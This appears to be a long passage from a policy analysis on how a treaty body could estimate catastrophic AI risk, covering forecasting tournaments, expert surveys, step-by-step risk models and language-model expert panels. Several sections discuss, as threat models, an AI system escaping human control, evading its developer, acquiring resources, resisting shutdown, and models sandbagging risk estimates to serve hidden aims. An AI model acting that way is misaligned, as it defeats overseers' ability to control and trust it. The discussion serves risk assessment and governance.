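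The extreme long-run forecasts could also have a more charitable explanation than bias. Someone who expects AI to surpass people in the 2040s and then become dangerous should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The worried participants also misjudged other people's views, which is better evidence of bias, but they could still be right about AI.

Discussion brought superforecasters closer together on some questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the standard deviation among experts grew by 35%. A body that kept its experts talking in the hope that they would agree on one number might end up with a wider range.

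Some participants blame the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for replies from a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas or unusually worried. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement very concerned with extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore reflects the views of AI experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risks, and their colleagues might give a lower or higher figure.

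### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting sub-questions) had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On three standard tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, language models reached scores that experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

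This is some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. But all four results probably reflect a single surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected. If so, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result, which would favour the experts by between two to one and four to one. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to one, the product of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities.

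Experts and superforecasters both expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Specialists seem inclined to expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to be a good assumption about AI in 2022.

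Across all resolved questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

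Formulas should not replace experts in forecasting AI catastrophe. A rule that predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and its forecasts would be correct every year until extinction happened, even if the risk were high.

### Why a good record does not settle the argument

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This matters more to an approval body than either group's errors about AI benchmarks, because a body choosing between rival estimates needs a reason to prefer one, and a forecaster's record is the most obvious impartial reason.

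Suppose an American company applies for permission to do a training run. The American government nominates ten forecasters who think the risk is tiny, and China, which wants the run stopped, nominates ten who think it is large. Both governments could choose only people with excellent records, and their panels could still disagree by a factor of a thousand. Accurate forecasters do not tend to hold one view, so the body could not use accuracy to choose a side. Admitting only the most accurate quarter of forecasters would improve the answers to short-run questions, but judging by the tournament, it would do little to narrow the range on extinction.

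The test was too weak to show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The groups differed little in accuracy, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. According to a passage quoted under the announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute, the people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. If both sides expected much the same world in 2025, events up to then couldn't show which side to believe about 2100.

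More questions will have answers in 2030, and the groups differ clearly on some of them. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. But the answer will be only indirect evidence about extinction. Among those who answered the organisers' follow-up survey, assuming that such AI arrives by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times after it, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once the technology exists.

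### Eight weeks between sceptics and the worried

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) met eleven experts who were worried about AI. The worried experts were not a random sample of experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them. Participants read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

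The sceptical and worried participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that small movement came from events outside the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

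The sceptical and worried groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as it was for many large mammals when humans reached new continents.

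Much of the project was a search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent testing group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid attempts to shut them down. But for a typical pair of forecasters who were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer should narrow the gap to only about 21.5 points on average.

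The effect is small partly because any consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the institute's example of a useful question, a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain reassuring event is 20% likely. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, which is 25. Her estimate would change a great deal only in the less likely case, and otherwise she would end up slightly more worried than before.

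Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have been deferring to friends, or they may have assumed that respected colleagues would only do so for a good reason. This could work badly under a treaty, because a government's experts would be waiting for one another to change their minds, and the government would have an interest in none of them doing so first.

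The groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low human wellbeing and large falls in population. On this broader question, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. So the sceptics do not think AI is safe. Several of them said that a 1% risk of extinction was already high, and one thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%.

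### Comparing definitions before numbers

Surveys of larger groups have produced figures that look far more alarming than the tournament's, partly because their definitions differ. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The 12.8% figure for false information comes from this survey. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are.

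| Exercise | What counts | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Tournament, catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dead, about 800 million people | 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters) |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction, or collapse for a million years | 2100 | 20% (worried), 0.12% (sceptics) |
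| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, assuming AI reaches human level | No date | 5% (AI researchers) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

A financial loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction. Cybercrime may already cost the world about $500 billion a year, according to the estimate Anterola and colleagues use. If AI raised that by a fifth, the increase would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are uneven, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also note that the tournament's much lower forecasts for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

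The tournament shows how much the definition matters. Its superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 100 times as likely as extinction by then. The definition can't explain everything, though. Nobody asked the superforecasters about a million deaths or $100 billion. Specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk, then rate only the risks they work on, are also probably more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Only a fraction of the panel, between 34 and 163 people, rated each risk.

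The 18 figures also do not give an overall probability. If each risk were 10% likely and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the smaller risks caused a catastrophe only when the largest risk did too, the overall probability would be 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall figure, and they caution against inferring one.

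Unlike most of these exercises, their study asked for the risk under two different policies. With "pragmatic" measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and the chance from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to about 7%. An approval body needs figures like these. But the question described the measures only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so each expert could imagine a different set. An approval body would have to ask about a specific decision, such as approving a particular training run with particular safeguards.

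Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, since the expected toll would be 100,000, but it is much less clear if the catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion. The expected loss would then be $10 billion over five years, and governments tolerate larger losses from ordinary crime. The panel's answers don't show which of these harms the panelists had in mind.

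### How the wording changes the answer

In 2022, AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers who publish on machine learning, asked random subsets of its respondents different questions about extinction. The median probability they gave was 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 10% for people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question, but the two medians can't both be right. The 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, produced the same medians. The second question probably drew higher estimates because spelling out how a disaster might happen makes it easier to imagine.

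The effect can be far larger among people who have never thought about the question. During the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the organisers instead asked for odds ("1 in how many?") and gave examples of very rare events, the median was roughly a million times lower. Because both the format and the examples changed, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

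An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting under its announcement, guessed that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's own participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. This seems likely, but a reader replied that a millionfold effect could be much smaller and still be large. The participants' briefing on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant who put the risk at 22% suspected that others had treated the briefing's 10% estimates as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go above them.

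Wording would be a serious problem under a treaty with a limit of one in a million. A government that wanted refusals could ask for percentages, and its rival could ask for odds and mention lightning strikes. Agreeing on one format in advance would stop this manipulation, but nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. The employee said in the same discussion that researchers had studied forecasts of low probabilities very little. In its review of the 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving such forecasts as future work.

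### What an approval body could use

The forecasts can support the claim that most forecasters think AI would exceed a very strict limit on risk. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% comes to about one in 20,000 per year, some 5,000 times the looser end of Russell's limit, one in 100 million. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* puts the lowest 5% of forecasts at or below 1.2 in 100 million per year, again leaving out participants who answered zero. So about 95% of those who gave a nonzero answer thought AI as a whole would exceed Russell's limit. If asking for odds had cut the superforecasters' median by a factor of a thousand, it would still have been about five times the limit.

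Two governments that trusted different experts could therefore agree that AI development as a whole fails a test as strict as Russell's, even if they disagreed about how dangerous it is. They could not do this with a looser limit, such as 1% by 2100, because the median estimates of AI experts and superforecasters fall on opposite sides of it.

The forecasts are much less useful for approving a single training run. Even if the body could divide the total risk among runs, it would have to trust a very small number, and the survey of the public shows how much such numbers can change with the wording.

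Forecasters can show their skill on narrower questions, such as whether somebody will steal a company's model within a year or whether a new model will pass a given cyber test. Both governments would see the answers, and within a few years they would know whose forecasts to trust on these questions. The body would then need a way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of a theft.

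## Whether step-by-step risk models can supply the number

To get from the chance of a theft to the chance of a catastrophe, engineers would list the steps in between, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities together. They call this probabilistic risk assessment. It suits disasters that have never happened, because people often have evidence about the separate steps.

### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

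The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to use the method on a large scale. Jackson and colleagues describe the two kinds of diagram it relied on. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

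Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone (all the numbers are invented). Each pump fails to start one time in 100, so if they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But both run off the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The fault tree combines both routes to failure, giving about a one in 900 chance of losing the cooling. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the event tree then gives core damage about once in 900,000 years. An engineer who overlooked the shared power supply would have estimated core damage once in ten million years, a risk 11 times too low.

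In 1978 a review group set up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that it could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had understated how uncertain they were. The following January the commission said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk reliable. The reviewers still thought the method sound, and nuclear regulators went on to use it widely. The study understated its uncertainty even though engineers could test reactor parts, so the stated range of an AI risk model deserves at least as much doubt.

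The method also fits AI less well. Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can list every credible accident for such a general technology, and Jackson and colleagues add that an AI system's errors may be hard to notice.

### From a test score to yearly damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly at SaferAI, is the most developed attempt to adapt the method to AI. It has six steps. Analysts first choose a scenario, defined by who attacks whom and how. They split its risk into factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They use records of past attacks to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then choose tests of AI ability that bear on these factors, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had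 an AI system with a given score. Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

An approval body could use this scheme to assess a planned training run from a forecast of the finished model's score, because experts can estimate the damage for a score that no AI model has reached yet.

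Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. They published their full working for one of them, in which gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. Their estimates for a world without useful AI were:

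| Factor | Best estimate | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each step |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting in, gaining control of more machines and encrypting the files. Multiplying all the model's inputs gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year.

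Even in cybercrime, where data are plentiful, the inputs are uncertain. The team got the figure of ten gangs by starting with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of the gangs targeted firms of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those, in turn, broke in through a software flaw. They had found figures ranging from 30% to 96% for quantities related to the share that both stole and encrypted data, and they admitted that the right one was unclear.

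But they could check the answer against real figures. It implies that each gang takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is believable. If all ransomware criminals earned at that rate, their total would be about $600 million a year. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

The team then estimated the yearly damage if the gangs had unrestricted use of the best AI of autumn 2025. The most likely value was $103 million, and the range, again from the 5th to the 95th percentile, was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year, the most likely value would be about a fifth of the limit, but the top of the range would be three and a half times the limit. For a hypothetical AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks in both hacking tests the team used, the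 most likely value nearly doubled to $196 million, and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The increase in the most likely value is small compared with the width of either range.

These figures came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. The team had invited 43 human specialists, and the nine who accepted each had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone. The humans expected AI to increase the damage much more, in places by over ten times as much as the simulated experts. For the other eight scenarios the team used only simulated experts, and in two of these the estimated damage fell when attackers gained access to AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than their starting ones, and cutting off a long upper tail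 lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. A regulator could not use them for a limit on catastrophe anyway, because the ransomware total is the sum of many attacks that cost about $800,000 each, and none would come near California's billion-dollar test for a single incident. The team also says that its experts gave ranges for average damage, which tend to miss rare extremes, and that decision-makers might prefer the probability of harm above a certain amount. A regulator would need that probability for a limit on catastrophe.

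### How the errors multiply

A chain of steps turns moderate uncertainty about each step into very large uncertainty about the result. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year at a catastrophic attack, and each attempt must succeed at five steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.05 a year, which is one every 20 years.

Now suppose that each 0.3 could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, so that the true value might be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the five errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors add up like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the combined error is √5 times as large as a single one. The result is then uncertain by a factor of 3 raised to the power √5, or about 12, either way. If all five errors go in the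 same direction, nothing cancels and the factor is 3⁵, or 243:

| Errors in the five steps | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One success in 240 years | One in 20 years | One in 2 years |
| All in the same direction | One in 5,000 years | One in 20 years | 12 a year |

The experts' uncertainty about each step is the same in both rows. How the errors are related determines whether a body with a limit of one success a year could rule out a breach, and experts are not usually asked about that.

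With AI, errors in the estimates for different steps are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that a system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it too, yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Asking experts about every connection quickly becomes impractical, because five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45. The SaferAI team partly addresses this by making the estimates for the steps depend on test scores and by drawing all the values in each round of the simulation from the same expert. If that expert is pessimistic about every step, the whole round is pessimistic, which partly explains why the team's ranges are so wide.

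Errors would also move together if a government chose the inputs. A state that wanted to approve a run could take the lower end of the ransomware team's published range for every factor, and a rival could take the upper end. If both kept the 6.4% unchanged, the first would get $1.7 million a year (one gang, 75 attempts, $350,000 per success) and the second $2.4 billion (40 gangs, 500 attempts, $1.9 million per success). The answers differ by a factor of over 1,400, although both governments stayed within the published ranges. If both published their inputs, reviewers could at least see which factors they disagreed about, which Murray and colleagues consider a main benefit of putting numbers on the steps. More research might settle a dispute over the number of gangs.

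### Bands and networks

One response to this uncertainty is to give up on exact probabilities. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, whose 2025 framework Murray and colleagues summarise, place risks in ten levels. Each level combines a band for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with a band for likelihood, and the likelihood bands are so broad that together they cover many orders of magnitude. They suggest estimating likelihood as

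P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Two governments are more likely to agree on a band than on a point, and a band avoids false precision. But uncertainty in the three factors still multiplies. If assessors can only place each factor within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. If the limit were set at the edge of a band, the governments would also argue about which side of it a training run was on, and the one that wanted approval would only need to move one factor down by one band.

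Another approach is to represent the connections between steps directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using a Bayesian network for this, with phishing as its case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Analysts can add defences to the diagram to see how much each one changes the result.

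In the five-step attack, suppose the attackers' AI system is equally likely to be strong, with each step succeeding half the time, or weak, with each step succeeding a tenth of the time. The average chance per step is still 30%. But a strong system completes all five steps about 3% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the overall chance is about 1.6%, more than six times the 0.24% that comes from multiplying the averages. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from about one every 20 years to about one every three years. So ignoring a cause that affects every step can make the estimate far too low, as well as making its range too narrow.

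Networks are also easy to update with new evidence. If the attackers complete the first step, the chance that their system is strong rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that they complete the next step rises from 30% to 43%. A body could revise its estimate the same way after each capability test or reported incident.

The tables are the weak point, because an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and somebody has to estimate all of them, often with hardly any data. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they struggle to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues, several of whom worked on the phishing network, acknowledge all these limitations. They also report that workshop participants doubted whether more detail is worth having when data are poor, because a detailed diagram can look accurate even when it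 is based on guesses.

### Language models in place of experts

All these methods need far more expert estimates than experts have time to give. An official study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) therefore test whether language models can replace the experts. They give a language model five expert roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and put these simulated experts through the Delphi method. Another copy of the model summarises the answers between rounds.

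Nobody knows the true probability that a given kind of attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz test their panels on questions with known answers. They hide one AI system's score on a hacking test and ask the panel to predict it from the other systems' scores. Panels run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three such tests. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight line. When the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and of the test, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one test and below zero on the other two. The panels were evidently using what they knew about the systems rather than patterns in the numbers.

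Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malicious software, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5 points. In a repeat of the ransomware study, the simulated panels matched the human medians well on probabilities but less well on counts, such as the number of gangs. Their estimates of ransom payments were also oddly low. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that most had misread the question, which concerned victims who pay, and had started from the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The researchers reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding and fixing this kind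 of misunderstanding could have taken months with human experts.

An approval body should be more cautious than these results suggest. The scores the panels predicted were ordinary percentages, and predicting them well is little evidence that a panel can tell one in a million from one in 10,000. On one test, the panels were furthest off when the hidden system was better than every system they had been shown, and an approval body is in that position whenever it reviews a frontier training run. In the third study, on sea levels, the simulated panels were close to the human experts for some near dates but diverged from them, and from each other, for later ones. For 2300, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 2.6.

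The panels' stated ranges were unreliable too. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. The simulated experts on a panel also agreed with each other too easily. In the ransomware study, five roles played by one language model differed by only 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 points after it, but the same role played by different language models still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. Agreement among five simulated experts is therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and comparing different language models is a better way to judge how uncertain the answer is.

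A more basic objection is that the method is circular, since it uses language models to estimate how dangerous language models are. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might recognise when they are being used this way and give answers that serve some other aim. The concern is strongest for the risk of losing control. If an AI system would hide its intentions from its developer, its estimate of how likely such systems are to do so is worthless. A milder version of the problem applies today, because a company could use its own model to produce the estimate that gets its next model approved, and any bias from training would carry over into the estimate.

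A body could reduce the problem by using older language models from several companies and countries. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, predicted the hidden scores about as well as the American models did. The United States and China could each run a panel on the same evidence and investigate where the results differ. But language models trained on much the same internet text may make the same mistakes, and for catastrophic risks there are no hidden scores to check them against. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust a machine's estimate even when it is as good as a person's. A minister explaining a refusal to a company would probably find the estimate even harder to defend if it came from a rival company's model.

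### What the total leaves out

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants' most important point for a probability limit was that many current models effectively give lower bounds, because analysts can only work through some of the ways things might go wrong. Each scenario they add raises the total, and any they miss count as zero. A lower bound can justify refusing a run, because if the total for the listed scenarios already exceeds the limit, the total for a complete list would too. Approving a run requires an upper bound, which would have to include everything left off the list.

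Even the lower bound is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The SaferAI team assumes that attackers can completely bypass an AI system's safeguards, and it doesn't model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Both choices raise the estimates for the nine scenarios, but leaving out all other kinds of attack lowers the total. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a developer whose application was refused could reasonably deny that the figure was a lower bound. To produce a lower bound, the analysts would have to choose cautiously low values throughout, and the result might then be too low to justify refusing any application.

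Modellers could add an allowance for unlisted scenarios. Under a strict limit, this allowance would often be larger than the probability of the listed scenarios, just as the chance of a flawed argument dominates the formula of Ord and colleagues. But the modellers have no diagram for the unlisted scenarios, so the allowance is another expert forecast.

No one can check the total against past catastrophes either, the way insurers check flood models against flood records. The workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see whether the result depends heavily on a guess. They can also list their assumptions and revisit an estimate when one proves wrong. Researchers can measure single steps in trials of novices with and without access to an AI system. Such a trial could replace a guess with a measurement for one of the five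 steps. If each of the five steps is uncertain by a factor of 3, measuring one exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the result from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9 if the errors are independent, and from 243 to 81 if they move together.

Risk models may be more dependable for comparisons. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models could give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank safeguards in the same order of usefulness. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study of malicious software, Opus 4.1 gave higher risks overall than the human experts but ranked the AI capability levels in the same order. This makes sense because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. If both sides' models showed that protecting an AI model from theft cuts the risk more than filtering its answers does, an approval body could require protection against theft first.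 But a ranking can't show whether the remaining risk is below one in a million.

### From cyberattacks to loss of control

Cyber misuse is the easiest case for step-by-step risk models because criminals attack firms every day, victims and investigators report some of the attacks, and specialists share a public catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, from which the SaferAI team took its steps. But victims also hide attacks to protect their reputations, criminals don't publish their failures, and incident reports rarely record whether AI played a part. As more criminals adopt AI, it will also get harder to tell what attacks would look like without it.

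The risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk so far, but the bound is loose. By the rule of three, 30 years without a deliberate engineered pandemic would show only that the yearly chance had been below about one in ten, and that record is little evidence of the risk from future attackers with better AI.

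Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, though they exclude risks that build up gradually through society, such as people slowly handing their decisions to machines. But several of the method's six steps have few inputs for loss of control, because there is no equivalent of the attack catalogue and no record of past attempts from which to estimate a baseline. In the ransomware model, experts took a known number of gangs and judged how much AI would increase it. Without AI there is no risk of losing control of AI, so the baseline is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. The team has the same problem with entirely new kinds of cyberattack, and says that modelling threats nobody has thought of would need a different approach. The probabilities of the separate steps in a scenario may not stay fixed either, since a system trying to escape control could look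 for the weakest safeguard and change its plan if one route failed.

A loss-of-control model might have five steps: an AI system tries to escape human control, its developer fails to notice, it gets money and computers elsewhere, people fail to shut it down, and mass deaths follow. Tests and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in provide some evidence about the first two steps. If researchers could estimate each of those to within a factor of 2, but each of the other three only to within a factor of 10, the overall probability would be uncertain by a factor of about 61 in either direction, assuming independent errors. Perfect knowledge of the first two steps would reduce that only to 54. If the errors were all in the same direction, which seems more likely when one very capable system carries out the whole plan, the factor would be 4,000, or 1,000 with perfect knowledge of the first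 two steps. Two governments could therefore accept the same test results for the early steps and still reach opposite decisions about a training run because they guessed differently about the last three.

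## Whether a rule could work on a range of estimates

Governments that disagree about the risk of a training run need to settle their disagreement only if the limit on acceptable risk lies between their estimates. If one government puts the risk at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, both would refuse the run under a limit of one in ten million, and both would approve it under a limit of one in 100.

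The tournament's median estimates for extinction through AI come to about 5 in 100,000 a year for superforecasters and 39 in 100,000 for AI experts, if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. A limit of one in a million a year would rule out AI development on either figure, and a limit of one in 1,000 a year would allow it on either. Between those limits, the result can depend on which estimate states use. For instance, a limit of one in 10,000 a year would rule out development on the experts' figure, which is about four times the limit, but allow it on the superforecasters' figure, which is about half the limit.

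These rates are for all AI development, and any one run would account for only part of them. They are also averages over the century, and both groups' forecasts were much lower for the next few years, which would matter most to a body reviewing runs in 2026. Up to 2030, the superforecasters' median is equivalent to about one in eight million a year and the experts' to one in 40,000. The limit of one in a million is between these two figures, whereas it was well below both groups' figures for the whole century.

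States could try to choose a limit that avoids the dispute, and existing limits vary enough to give them some choice. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of one in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is one in a billion. But if every credible estimate for every run lies on the same side of the limit, states have in effect decided every case in advance, and the estimates make no difference. A limit that separates dangerous runs from safe ones will sometimes lie inside the range of estimates. The body then needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one.

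### Three averages and what a state could do with them

Suppose five assessors review the same run and put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10. The limit is one in 1,000.

The verdict on the same five estimates depends on how they are combined. Their arithmetic mean is 2.2%, which is 22 times the limit, so the run fails. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.06%, so the run passes. Their median is exactly 0.1%, so the run passes if the treaty's wording is "no higher than" but fails if it is "below".

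A state that knew the formula could exploit it through its choice of assessor:

| Rule | Original panel | Lowest estimate moved to one in a billion | Highest estimate moved to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.06% | 0.016% | 0.09% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 2.2% | 10.2% |

A government that wants approval can cut the geometric mean to a quarter of its value by replacing one optimist with a more extreme one, which barely changes the arithmetic mean. A government that wants a refusal can more than quadruple the arithmetic mean by appointing someone more alarmed, but the geometric mean would stay below the limit.

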